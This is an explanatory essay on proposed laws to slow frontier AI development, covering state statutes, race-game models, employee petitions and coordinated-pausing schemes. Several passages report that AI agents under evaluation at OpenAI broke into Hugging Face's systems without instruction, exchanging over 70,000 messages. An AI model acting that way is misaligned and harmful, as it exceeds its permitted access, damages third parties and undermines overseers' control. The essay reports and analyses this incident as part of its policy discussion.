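# Laws to slow AI development, and what developers' support for them reveals

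## What slowing AI development by law means, and how it came to be proposed

A law to slow AI development would limit how quickly companies may make their most advanced AI systems more capable. Neither the United States nor the European Union has such a law. During 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies, some of their employees and a number of legislators began asking for one. In December, a California senator introduced a bill that would let a state agency cap the computing power a company uses for research.

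Can a law make competing AI companies slow down together when each has reason to keep going? A company is already free to slow down on its own, so when its chief executive asks for a legal limit, is he admitting that the company would not hold back without one?

Writers on this subject use "control" in two senses and shift between them. A company controls its own pace if it can decide to train its next model six months later than it might, and keep to that decision while its rivals press ahead. It controls its AI systems if they do what it intends and stop when told to. A company could have perfectly obedient models and still face too much competition to slow down for a year. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) uses both senses in one sentence, criticizing an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that nobody can "reliably control". The name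 of the California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, has the same ambiguity. It refers to control over the machines, but judging by Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the bill would mostly restrain companies.

### The terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators instead use compute, the processing power that goes into training and running a model. They measure the total for a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. New York's law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to a summary by the insurance publisher IRMI. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations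 a second without a break, would need about 116 days to perform that many. The threshold only determines which companies the law covers, so a developer that has passed 10^26 may go on to 10^27 without asking anyone for permission.

Capabilities research is the research, experiments and training a developer does to make models more capable rather than safer. Much of it consists of experiments far smaller than the final training run, which is one reason a threshold for single runs is a poor way to control a company's overall pace.

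Most of the urgency comes from the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same, and each round may go faster than the last. Writers differ on how much of the work AI must do before the term applies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet". Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), applied the term to AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. AI progress over the summer may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from a looser use of the term. A law that takes effect when recursive self-improvement begins would have to specify which meaning it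 uses, because under the looser one it has already begun.

### Pause, pacing, ban and safety standard

A pause is a temporary halt to training or improving frontier models. Pacing means that a developer keeps going but deliberately develops capabilities more slowly than it could. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He wants companies to take "adequate time" to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He does not specify how long that is, so a company in a hurry could decide that two weeks was adequate.

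Drafters of bills have to be more specific, and they have two main tools. One is a research compute cap, a legal maximum on the share of a developer's compute that may go to capabilities research. The other is a deployment lag, a required wait before a developer may use a newly trained model inside the company to help build the next one. If a developer needs four months to build each model with the help of the last, a two-month wait would lengthen the cycle to six months, and the company would build two generations a year instead of three. That is roughly the largest slowdown such a wait could cause, since researchers would presumably keep working with the older model in the meantime.

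A ban has no end date. The 2023 letter proposed a six-month halt, but one of its precedents better supports a ban. Its signatories argued that society had "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies, and gave human cloning and the editing of inheritable human genes as examples. Many countries prohibit reproductive cloning outright, with no date set for lifting the prohibition.

The fourth possibility, a safety standard, slows development only as a side effect. Aircraft certification is the usual comparison. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test powerful models for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that the government be able to block a model that fails. A developer whose models pass quickly would lose hardly any time under this scheme, whereas a limit on pace would make it wait even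 if its model were perfectly safe.

A rule's effect also depends on which step it delays. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for the federal government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before public release, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. That wait delays customers' access, but it does not by itself stop the company from using the model internally to develop its successor, which is the part of recursive self-improvement that worries people most.

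### What the laws already require

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, but only California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is in force so far. It took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a high-compute model, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, and puts the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. According to the official digest carried by CalMatters, a large developer must write, implement and publish a frontier AI framework. This document sets out how the company tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

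New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California in most of this but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

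Illinois followed on 6 July. Its law goes furthest beyond those of the other two states in requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit obligations begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

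The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Lawyers and policy analysts see the American laws moving toward similar requirements. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says the three state laws appear to be deliberately coordinated, with each adding requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish safety frameworks and carry them out.

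None of these laws limits how fast a company can develop AI. A developer in California may double its research compute every month if it publishes its framework, follows it and reports what goes wrong. SB 53 could slow development only indirectly, by making a company liable if its framework says it will stop training under certain conditions and it doesn't. But the company decides whether to make that commitment, and it can change it later if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

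In the three state laws, legislators settled for disclosure. John Bailey compares the laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Amodei gives much the same reason for Anthropic's support of all three. He says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed them. By June 2026 he thought the dangers had arrived and disclosure was no longer enough.

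### From the 2023 letter to the bills of December 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter on 22 March 2023. The signatories asked every AI lab to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies, which would use the time to agree on safety protocols for outside experts to audit. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly. By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatories, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

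No developer paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced an AI company of his own, xAI, that July.

The letter contains an earlier version of the present debate, which readers at the time mostly overlooked. It quotes OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute" for new models. A developer had therefore already described pacing, though without using the word. The signatories replied that the time for such limits had come. Amodei still thinks they were wrong about 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them in the time gained.

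The main change in 2026 was the evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic published much of it in June. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. On a standard exercise in making a small AI model's training code run faster, the company's best model averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025 and about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

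Anthropic produced these figures about its own product, and they measure different things. It concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code without measuring their value. In a poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that the best model made them about four times as productive, which the company also thinks is somewhat high. It reports that Claude remains much weaker at choosing which problems to work on, and that may be the part that matters. Still, the upward trend is hard to dispute. The length of task that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. METR, an independent evaluation group, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests can measure.

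In a 4 June passage quoted by Scientific American, Anthropic concluded from this trend that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier work, which is weaker than calling for a slowdown. By September, OpenAI was also writing about the trend. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had published two pieces on recursive self-improvement on the same day, one of which used the abbreviation "RSI" without spelling it out.

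Then, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that people outside the industry could understand. AI agents it was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone telling them to. Thousands of agents had taken part and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to outside investigators' findings reported in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The damage was small.

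The incident is evidence about control over AI systems, but by itself it doesn't show whether companies can control their pace. People connected the two by arguing, more and more openly from the summer on, that safety work was falling behind capabilities and needed time to catch up. Employees of AI companies published a letter in July, and Amodei's essay on pacing followed in September. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported the essay within days. Their support did not necessarily extend to every part of it. Altman promised to match Anthropic's one immediate commitment, to give independent evaluators employee-like access, while Hassabis praised the direction but thought some elements needed another look. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the evaluators but also wanted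 the benefits of AI to spread faster.

The companies kept advertising their speed in the meantime. In November, Willison quoted Anthropic as expecting Claude to come to discover "compute multipliers entirely by itself", and expecting these to arrive faster and faster. Compute multipliers are improvements in method that get more out of the same chips. Two months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had written that such a process should go ahead "very carefully, if at all".

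The midterm elections of November 2026 produced a Congress interested in regulating AI, though Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would still have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. California's legislators acted first, introducing two bills on the opening day of their new session in December. AB 1 is closer to a safety standard and would require developers to assess and address severe risks before they use a model, even internally. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would allow both research compute caps and deployment lags. Newsweek also reported an obstacle to both bills, a bipartisan draft in Congress called the Great American AI Act, which would override, or preempt, state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody has formally introduced that draft, but if Congress passed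 it as written, California could lose the power to limit the pace of development before using it.

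## Why no developer wants to slow down alone

Becker's bill, or any other legal limit on pace, would be unnecessary if developers slowed down whenever they thought it wise. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each would like the whole industry to slow down, but none wants to go first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written at OpenAI, describe this in some detail as a collective action problem, in which all the parties would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it does better by defecting.

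Suppose the first company to build a certain kind of system earns more than the second, and the second more than the third. One company cuts its safety testing to save time. Its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' get worse, so they cut their testing too. The companies finish in about the same order as they would have anyway, but with more dangerous products, and all of them would have preferred that nobody cut testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that a developer that delays a release for more tests risks losing customers to a less careful competitor.

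Drug companies also profit from being early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm from an unsafe one would fall on people who never bought it.

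The argument depends on a first-mover advantage, which the three researchers concede may not exist. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may deploy too early when being first is an advantage, but may wait when they can learn from a rival's experiments.

For Askell and colleagues, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of spending on safety, however hard it competes on everything else. Pacing would require a company to hold back on capability itself, which is what its customers pay for, so the temptation to cheat is presumably larger.

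### A race model from 2013

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus a number called enmity if a rival's AI works. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

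In a Nash equilibrium, no team gains by changing its choice alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1, which is full safety. With a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, two teams choose full safety and there is no disaster. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

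Disaster is more likely when teams know how capable they are. With the same numbers, if each of the two teams learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33%. If both capabilities are public, it is 42%. With five teams, it is about 67% in both cases. A team that knows it is only just behind can see that taking slightly more risk would win the race, and the leader can see this too. When everything is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, so with an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of only 0.3. Extra teams always add danger when capabilities are fully public or fully unknown. But when each team knows only its own capability, a larger field can be safer, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

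Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain when two firms can continuously adjust their speed. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The earlier model gives the opposite result, but its teams choose only once and can't respond to each other, and they learn how capable a rival is, not whether it is holding back. Developers do watch and respond to each other, so the newer model is the better guide on this point.

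### Two games

Most people who write about the AI race call it a prisoner's dilemma. Some call it an assurance game, or stag hunt. In the table, two developers each choose to pace or to race. The payoffs are in arbitrary units, and higher is better.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 2 each |
| One races, the other paces | racer 4, pacer 0 | racer 3, pacer 0 |

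In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets 1 more by racing than by pacing, whatever the other developer does: 4 instead of 3 if the other paces, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. Trust doesn't change this, because a developer that is certain its rival will pace still gets 1 more by racing.

A law can change this by punishing racing, but only if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds 1. If inspectors catch a quarter of violations, the penalty must be greater than 4, everything the racer stood to earn. If they catch 80%, a penalty of just over 1.25 is enough. Legislators who are unwilling to impose large fines therefore have to fund good inspectors.

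Repeated play can give developers some of the incentive to pace that a law would. Suppose the developers play the same game repeatedly, and each paces until the other races, then races in every later round. A developer that races first gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later one, so pacing is worthwhile if it values the next round at more than a third of the present one. This is why Askell and colleagues regard one-shot games as too pessimistic. But they add that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-shot game, because a single round might decide the winner. Recursive self-improvement would be progress of that kind.

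In the assurance game, a developer that is sure its rival will pace wants to pace too, because it gets 4 from pacing and only 3 from racing. It races only for fear of pacing alone and getting 0. If it puts the chance that its rival will pace at *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* from pacing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so pacing is better when *p* is above two thirds. If each developer puts that chance at 60%, both race, although both would prefer that both pace and neither would break a deal it expected the other to keep.

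Here verification may get developers to slow down, as penalties do in the prisoner's dilemma. An inspector who can show each developer that the other has slowed down raises *p*, perhaps enough that no fine is needed. Penalties still help, since an expected penalty of 1 lowers the required *p* from two thirds to one third.

### Which game are developers playing?

A philosophy teacher argued in August 2026, in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, that whether the race is one depends on how likely a catastrophe is. In this model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligent AI. If one side builds it, that side either wins a prize at the other's expense or loses control of the system, which is a disaster for both. The expected gain from racing against someone who has stopped is therefore the prize times the chance of keeping control, minus the disaster times the chance of losing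 it. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the expected gain is zero at a 10% risk. Below that risk, each side gains by racing even if the other has stopped, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, the race is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to stop if the other does too.

The post cites Amodei's and Musk's public estimates of the risk, both 10% or more, which may put them in an assurance game. But this depends heavily on how the value of winning compares with the harm of disaster. One commenter objected that an executive who hopes AI will cure ageing might value winning far more than the post assumes. If winning were as good as disaster is bad, the crossover would move to 50%, and few people who run AI companies put the risk that high.

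Fudenberg and Koh get a similar pattern from a richer model. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than the firms can advance capability. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium in which firms respond only to the current situation. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are possible, as in an assurance game. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can pace without government intervention.

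The two firms are jointly better off pacing only if the hazard of racing exceeds the profit growth they give up. Suppose profits would grow by 30% a year with both firms at full speed, and safety advances at half that speed. Pacing would lower that growth by 15 percentage points, so the hazard would have to be above roughly 15% a year before restraint made sense even for the two firms jointly. This assumes the firms count a disaster only as lost profit. Profit alone is therefore an unreliable reason for restraint, though executives who also care about people dying would pace at a lower risk.

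The prisoner's dilemma probably fits most of what developers compete over from month to month. Few executives would say that releasing a model four weeks early carries a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and an early release does win customers. An assurance game may better describe handing AI research over to AI systems, because the people doing it think the danger is large and shared. The same two companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma over a product launch and an assurance game over recursive self-improvement.

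### Unequal leads, larger fields and the belief in one's own care

The table includes only two developers, and they are identical, whereas some real developers are further ahead than others. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety and then waits for either safety or its rival to catch up. Waiting is worth less to the leader as its rival gets closer, which is why Askell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when the frontrunners are close.

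There is some behavioural evidence for this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's previous move. It is unclear how far this carries over to companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game in which the unsafe choice earns 1.4 more in every round whatever the opponent does, and the only downside is a growing risk to the player who takes it. But much of the worry about AI is that one company's accident would hurt everybody.

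Assurance is harder to get with more developers. Suppose five developers play the assurance game and pacing works only if all of them pace. Each will pace only if it believes there is more than a two-thirds chance that all four others will too. If it treats their choices as independent, it needs about 90% confidence in each. At 80% confidence in each, the chance that all four pace is only 41%, which is too low, so everyone races. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related point that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

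In most formal models from 2026, a race with more firms is more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and adding firms shifts the industry's total resources toward speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), even though each expects that reaching it will do the firm more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the race, so the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win.

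*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the same idea by modeling the period from when AI automates the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
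| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The gap arises because a lab in a race demands more safety in return for waiting. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25%, which makes up for getting the money later. A lab racing two others wants a reduction of 8.3% for the same delay. Of this, 0.25 percentage points again make up for getting the money later. Another 0.5 points arise because the lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 points make up for the better chance of taking the prize from a rival that it gives up by waiting.

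These figures are easy to misuse. The 18 months and the 75% for three racing labs are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest to 7.5 so that racing labs would behave as they do in that scenario. The 69 months is a result, but it comes from labs cutting capabilities research to 0.06% of their compute, which is effectively a pause. The version with at most a year's delay is closer to anything a legislature might pass, and it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. The direction of the results holds when the inputs change, and so does the finding that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

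The models differ on whether rivals slow down when one developer does. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues expect that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors will slow down too. In Gan's model, when one lab holds back a little, its rivals slow down only if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab would be worth without it, where *N* is the number of labs. With two labs, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times what each lab would otherwise be worth, and with five, it must be more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller than that, the rivals speed up.

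Finally, each developer may believe that it is safer than average. In the philosophy teacher's model, with disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, suppose everyone agrees that the average developer has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. If each developer applied that number to itself, racing against a rival that had stopped would be worth −0.5, on a scale where winning is worth 1. But suppose each sincerely believes that its own chance is only 5% because its safety team is better, though they can't all be right. Racing would then seem to each to be worth +0.5, so each would want to race even if the rest had stopped.

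This belief also makes slowing down alone look worse. In the assurance game, a developer that thinks its rivals are reckless might value being left behind at −4 instead of 0. It would then want to be 86% sure that the others will slow down too, up from 67%, before slowing down itself. That makes it notable when a developer doesn't claim to be more responsible than its rivals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, didn't exempt his own lab when he wrote that "no lab" had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

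### What the people inside say

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's saved copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A week later, the Office of Josh Gottheimer put the total above 1,300 in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026).

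The signers warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", but that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down on its own. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

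The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. They name no speed limit, no event that should trigger one and no particular law. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They want a pause to be possible later, with a third party to support it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the letter's wording as about the strongest that so many senior people would sign. He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks it still plays down the danger.

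The signers' rank is more impressive than their number. Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did Pachocki, Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief scientist) and Anca Dragan (Google's head of AI safety). Mowshowitz reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that puts the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

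Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, was one of seventy signers who left public comments. He wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race" and that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and concluded that people must coordinate to survive. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Gao's words fit that and an assurance game equally well, since nobody stops alone in either.

Some of the other comments suggest a prisoner's dilemma, and others an assurance game. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition rewards whoever is "willing to move fastest and accept the most risk", which is the temptation in a prisoner's dilemma. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, felt that competition was keeping the labs' work on catastrophic risks to a minimum, even though most industry leaders think things could go terribly wrong. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because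 the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in both countries and at every lab could see that the others also wanted to slow down. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. Players in an assurance game lack this knowledge, but having it would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote more bluntly that "we can't do this unless everyone does."

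The signers may also be describing different races. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought coordination among American labs could be straightforward and worried far more about an arms race with China. The signers disagree about how urgent the matter is, too. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, while Micah Carroll of OpenAI could imagine wanting an indefinite ban in the near future.

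All this is decent evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure, but weaker evidence of how the companies would behave. An engineer who fears a catastrophe doesn't have to justify poor quarterly results to investors, and the people who chose to comment are unlikely to be typical of the roughly 96% of staff who hadn't signed.

### Telling the games apart

We can't tell from developers' statements of support which game they are in. In both games, every developer prefers everyone slowing down to everyone racing, so it can sincerely ask for a common slowdown. The games differ in how a developer behaves once it is confident that its rivals are holding back.

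The cleanest test would be a trial with inspection and no fines. Several developers would cap their research compute, and inspectors would give each of them reliable monthly reports of how much the others were using. If the caps held, that would point to an assurance game, whereas a gradual rise in compute use while everyone knew the rest were complying would point to a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has run such a trial, and antitrust law might make one difficult.

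Internal documents would be the next best evidence. A company's forecasts might show what it expected to gain from six months alone at the frontier, and how likely it thought a catastrophe was. If a developer privately put the risk at 1%, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma even if its chief executive spoke of 10% in public. Natural experiments are less informative than they look. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face breach, and it would be useful to know whether competitors also slowed down or tried to get further ahead. But a company whose agents have just broken into another company has reasons to stop that its competitors don't share.

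A legislator doesn't need to know whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Askell and colleagues note that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve the corresponding assurance game, while the reverse isn't true. A law with adequate penalties would therefore work in either case, but a scheme that only let developers verify each other's restraint would fail if they still stood to gain by cheating. If the penalties proved unnecessary, the law would have led to some needless fines and been harder to pass. Both approaches need inspection, because penalties won't deter developers if nobody can tell who is racing.

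## The case for voluntary restraint and private agreement

Developers can let inspectors in without a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with the outside evaluators it had promised to embed among its staff. If the race is an assurance game, inspectors like these may be enough. Anthropic has nearly described itself as a player in that game. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes its statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

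A private arrangement also has practical attractions. Perhaps half a dozen companies would have to accept it, whereas a federal law needs the approval of both houses of Congress and usually the president. The people who drafted it would know which experiments matter most for progress, and they could rewrite it within weeks if they got it wrong. John Schulman of Thinking Machines has called on companies to work out how to coordinate before government acts. Even people who expect a law eventually could agree with him, because legislators would then have a tested scheme to copy.

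### The race to the top

Amodei thinks good practice can spread without any agreement, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When one company adopts a safety practice and does well, its rivals copy the practice because they are losing something without it. His main example is recruiting. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to mention it to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

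This works only if the recruits, customers and good press the practice brings a company are worth more than what the company gives up by adopting it. The reward may be large, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. Rivals also run little legal risk, since they can copy each other without talking.

The evidence is mostly Amodei's recollection, and he doesn't say how many practices failed to spread. The best public example of one that did spread is probably the use of embedded evaluators. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment within days, and before the end of September six companies had accepted outside audits in an accord with the White House. But OpenAI's agents had broken into another company two months earlier, and the government was involved by then, so competition for recruits was hardly the only cause.

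A company that works with evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time, but one that slows down loses customers and probably some researchers. In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, the admiration a developer earned by pacing would have to be worth more than the 1 it gains by racing, and nobody has shown that it is.

Amodei also concedes that a company has more influence on its rivals when it leads, but that leading speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic has handled this imperfectly but well enough, and says it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Still, a company that believes its influence depends on being in front always has a reason not to fall six months behind. Amodei is the main advocate of the race to the top, but even he doesn't expect it to set the pace of development by itself. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period and a training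 delay of its own, yet his November essay is largely a proposal for legislation, including speed limits.

### Sacks's reply

David Sacks, who was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks worried companies should hold back without waiting for the government. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his September reply to Amodei and Altman. Sacks told them that "the easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them "to agree not to build it", since they are the frontier. He said they should stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm their products cause.

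Sacks is right that a company needs nobody's permission to delay its own next model. But if each company decides alone, none can be sure that the others will delay too, so they keep racing. An agreement to delay may break the antitrust law that he doesn't want to waive for them.

Product liability is a more serious alternative. A company that expects to pay for the damage it does has a reason to be careful, and officials don't have to decide how fast development should go. Liability works best when the harm is moderate and easy to trace. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so it would have too little reason to avoid the catastrophes people fear most. As Constantin notes, the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless.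 But the EU is adding this to the AI Act's testing and reporting requirements, whereas Sacks wants liability instead of an approval process.

### Four ways to coordinate a pause

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) is the most developed plan for a private agreement. It proposes that developers stop work whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability. Developers or outsiders first test frontier models for abilities such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to create biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, keeps it from users and halts work on similar models. Once told, the other developers stop work on similar models too. The first developer then contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

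During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research, so that nobody else could quickly build the same thing. Participants could not release the weights of frontier models openly, because they would be unable to restrict access to them later.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The last column of the table gives the antitrust risk as Felstead assesses it.

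| Version | Who tests | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together | High |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor | Lower, but real |
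| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator, with fines | The regulator | Largely gone |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start. Developers publish their test results, other researchers examine them, and public pressure pushes developers to pause when the results are bad. It can also adapt quickly, since one bad incident may change what the public expects faster than a legislature could change a law. But a developer that runs its own tests can choose tests its models will pass, and it may care more about money or prestige than about criticism. Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other three versions.

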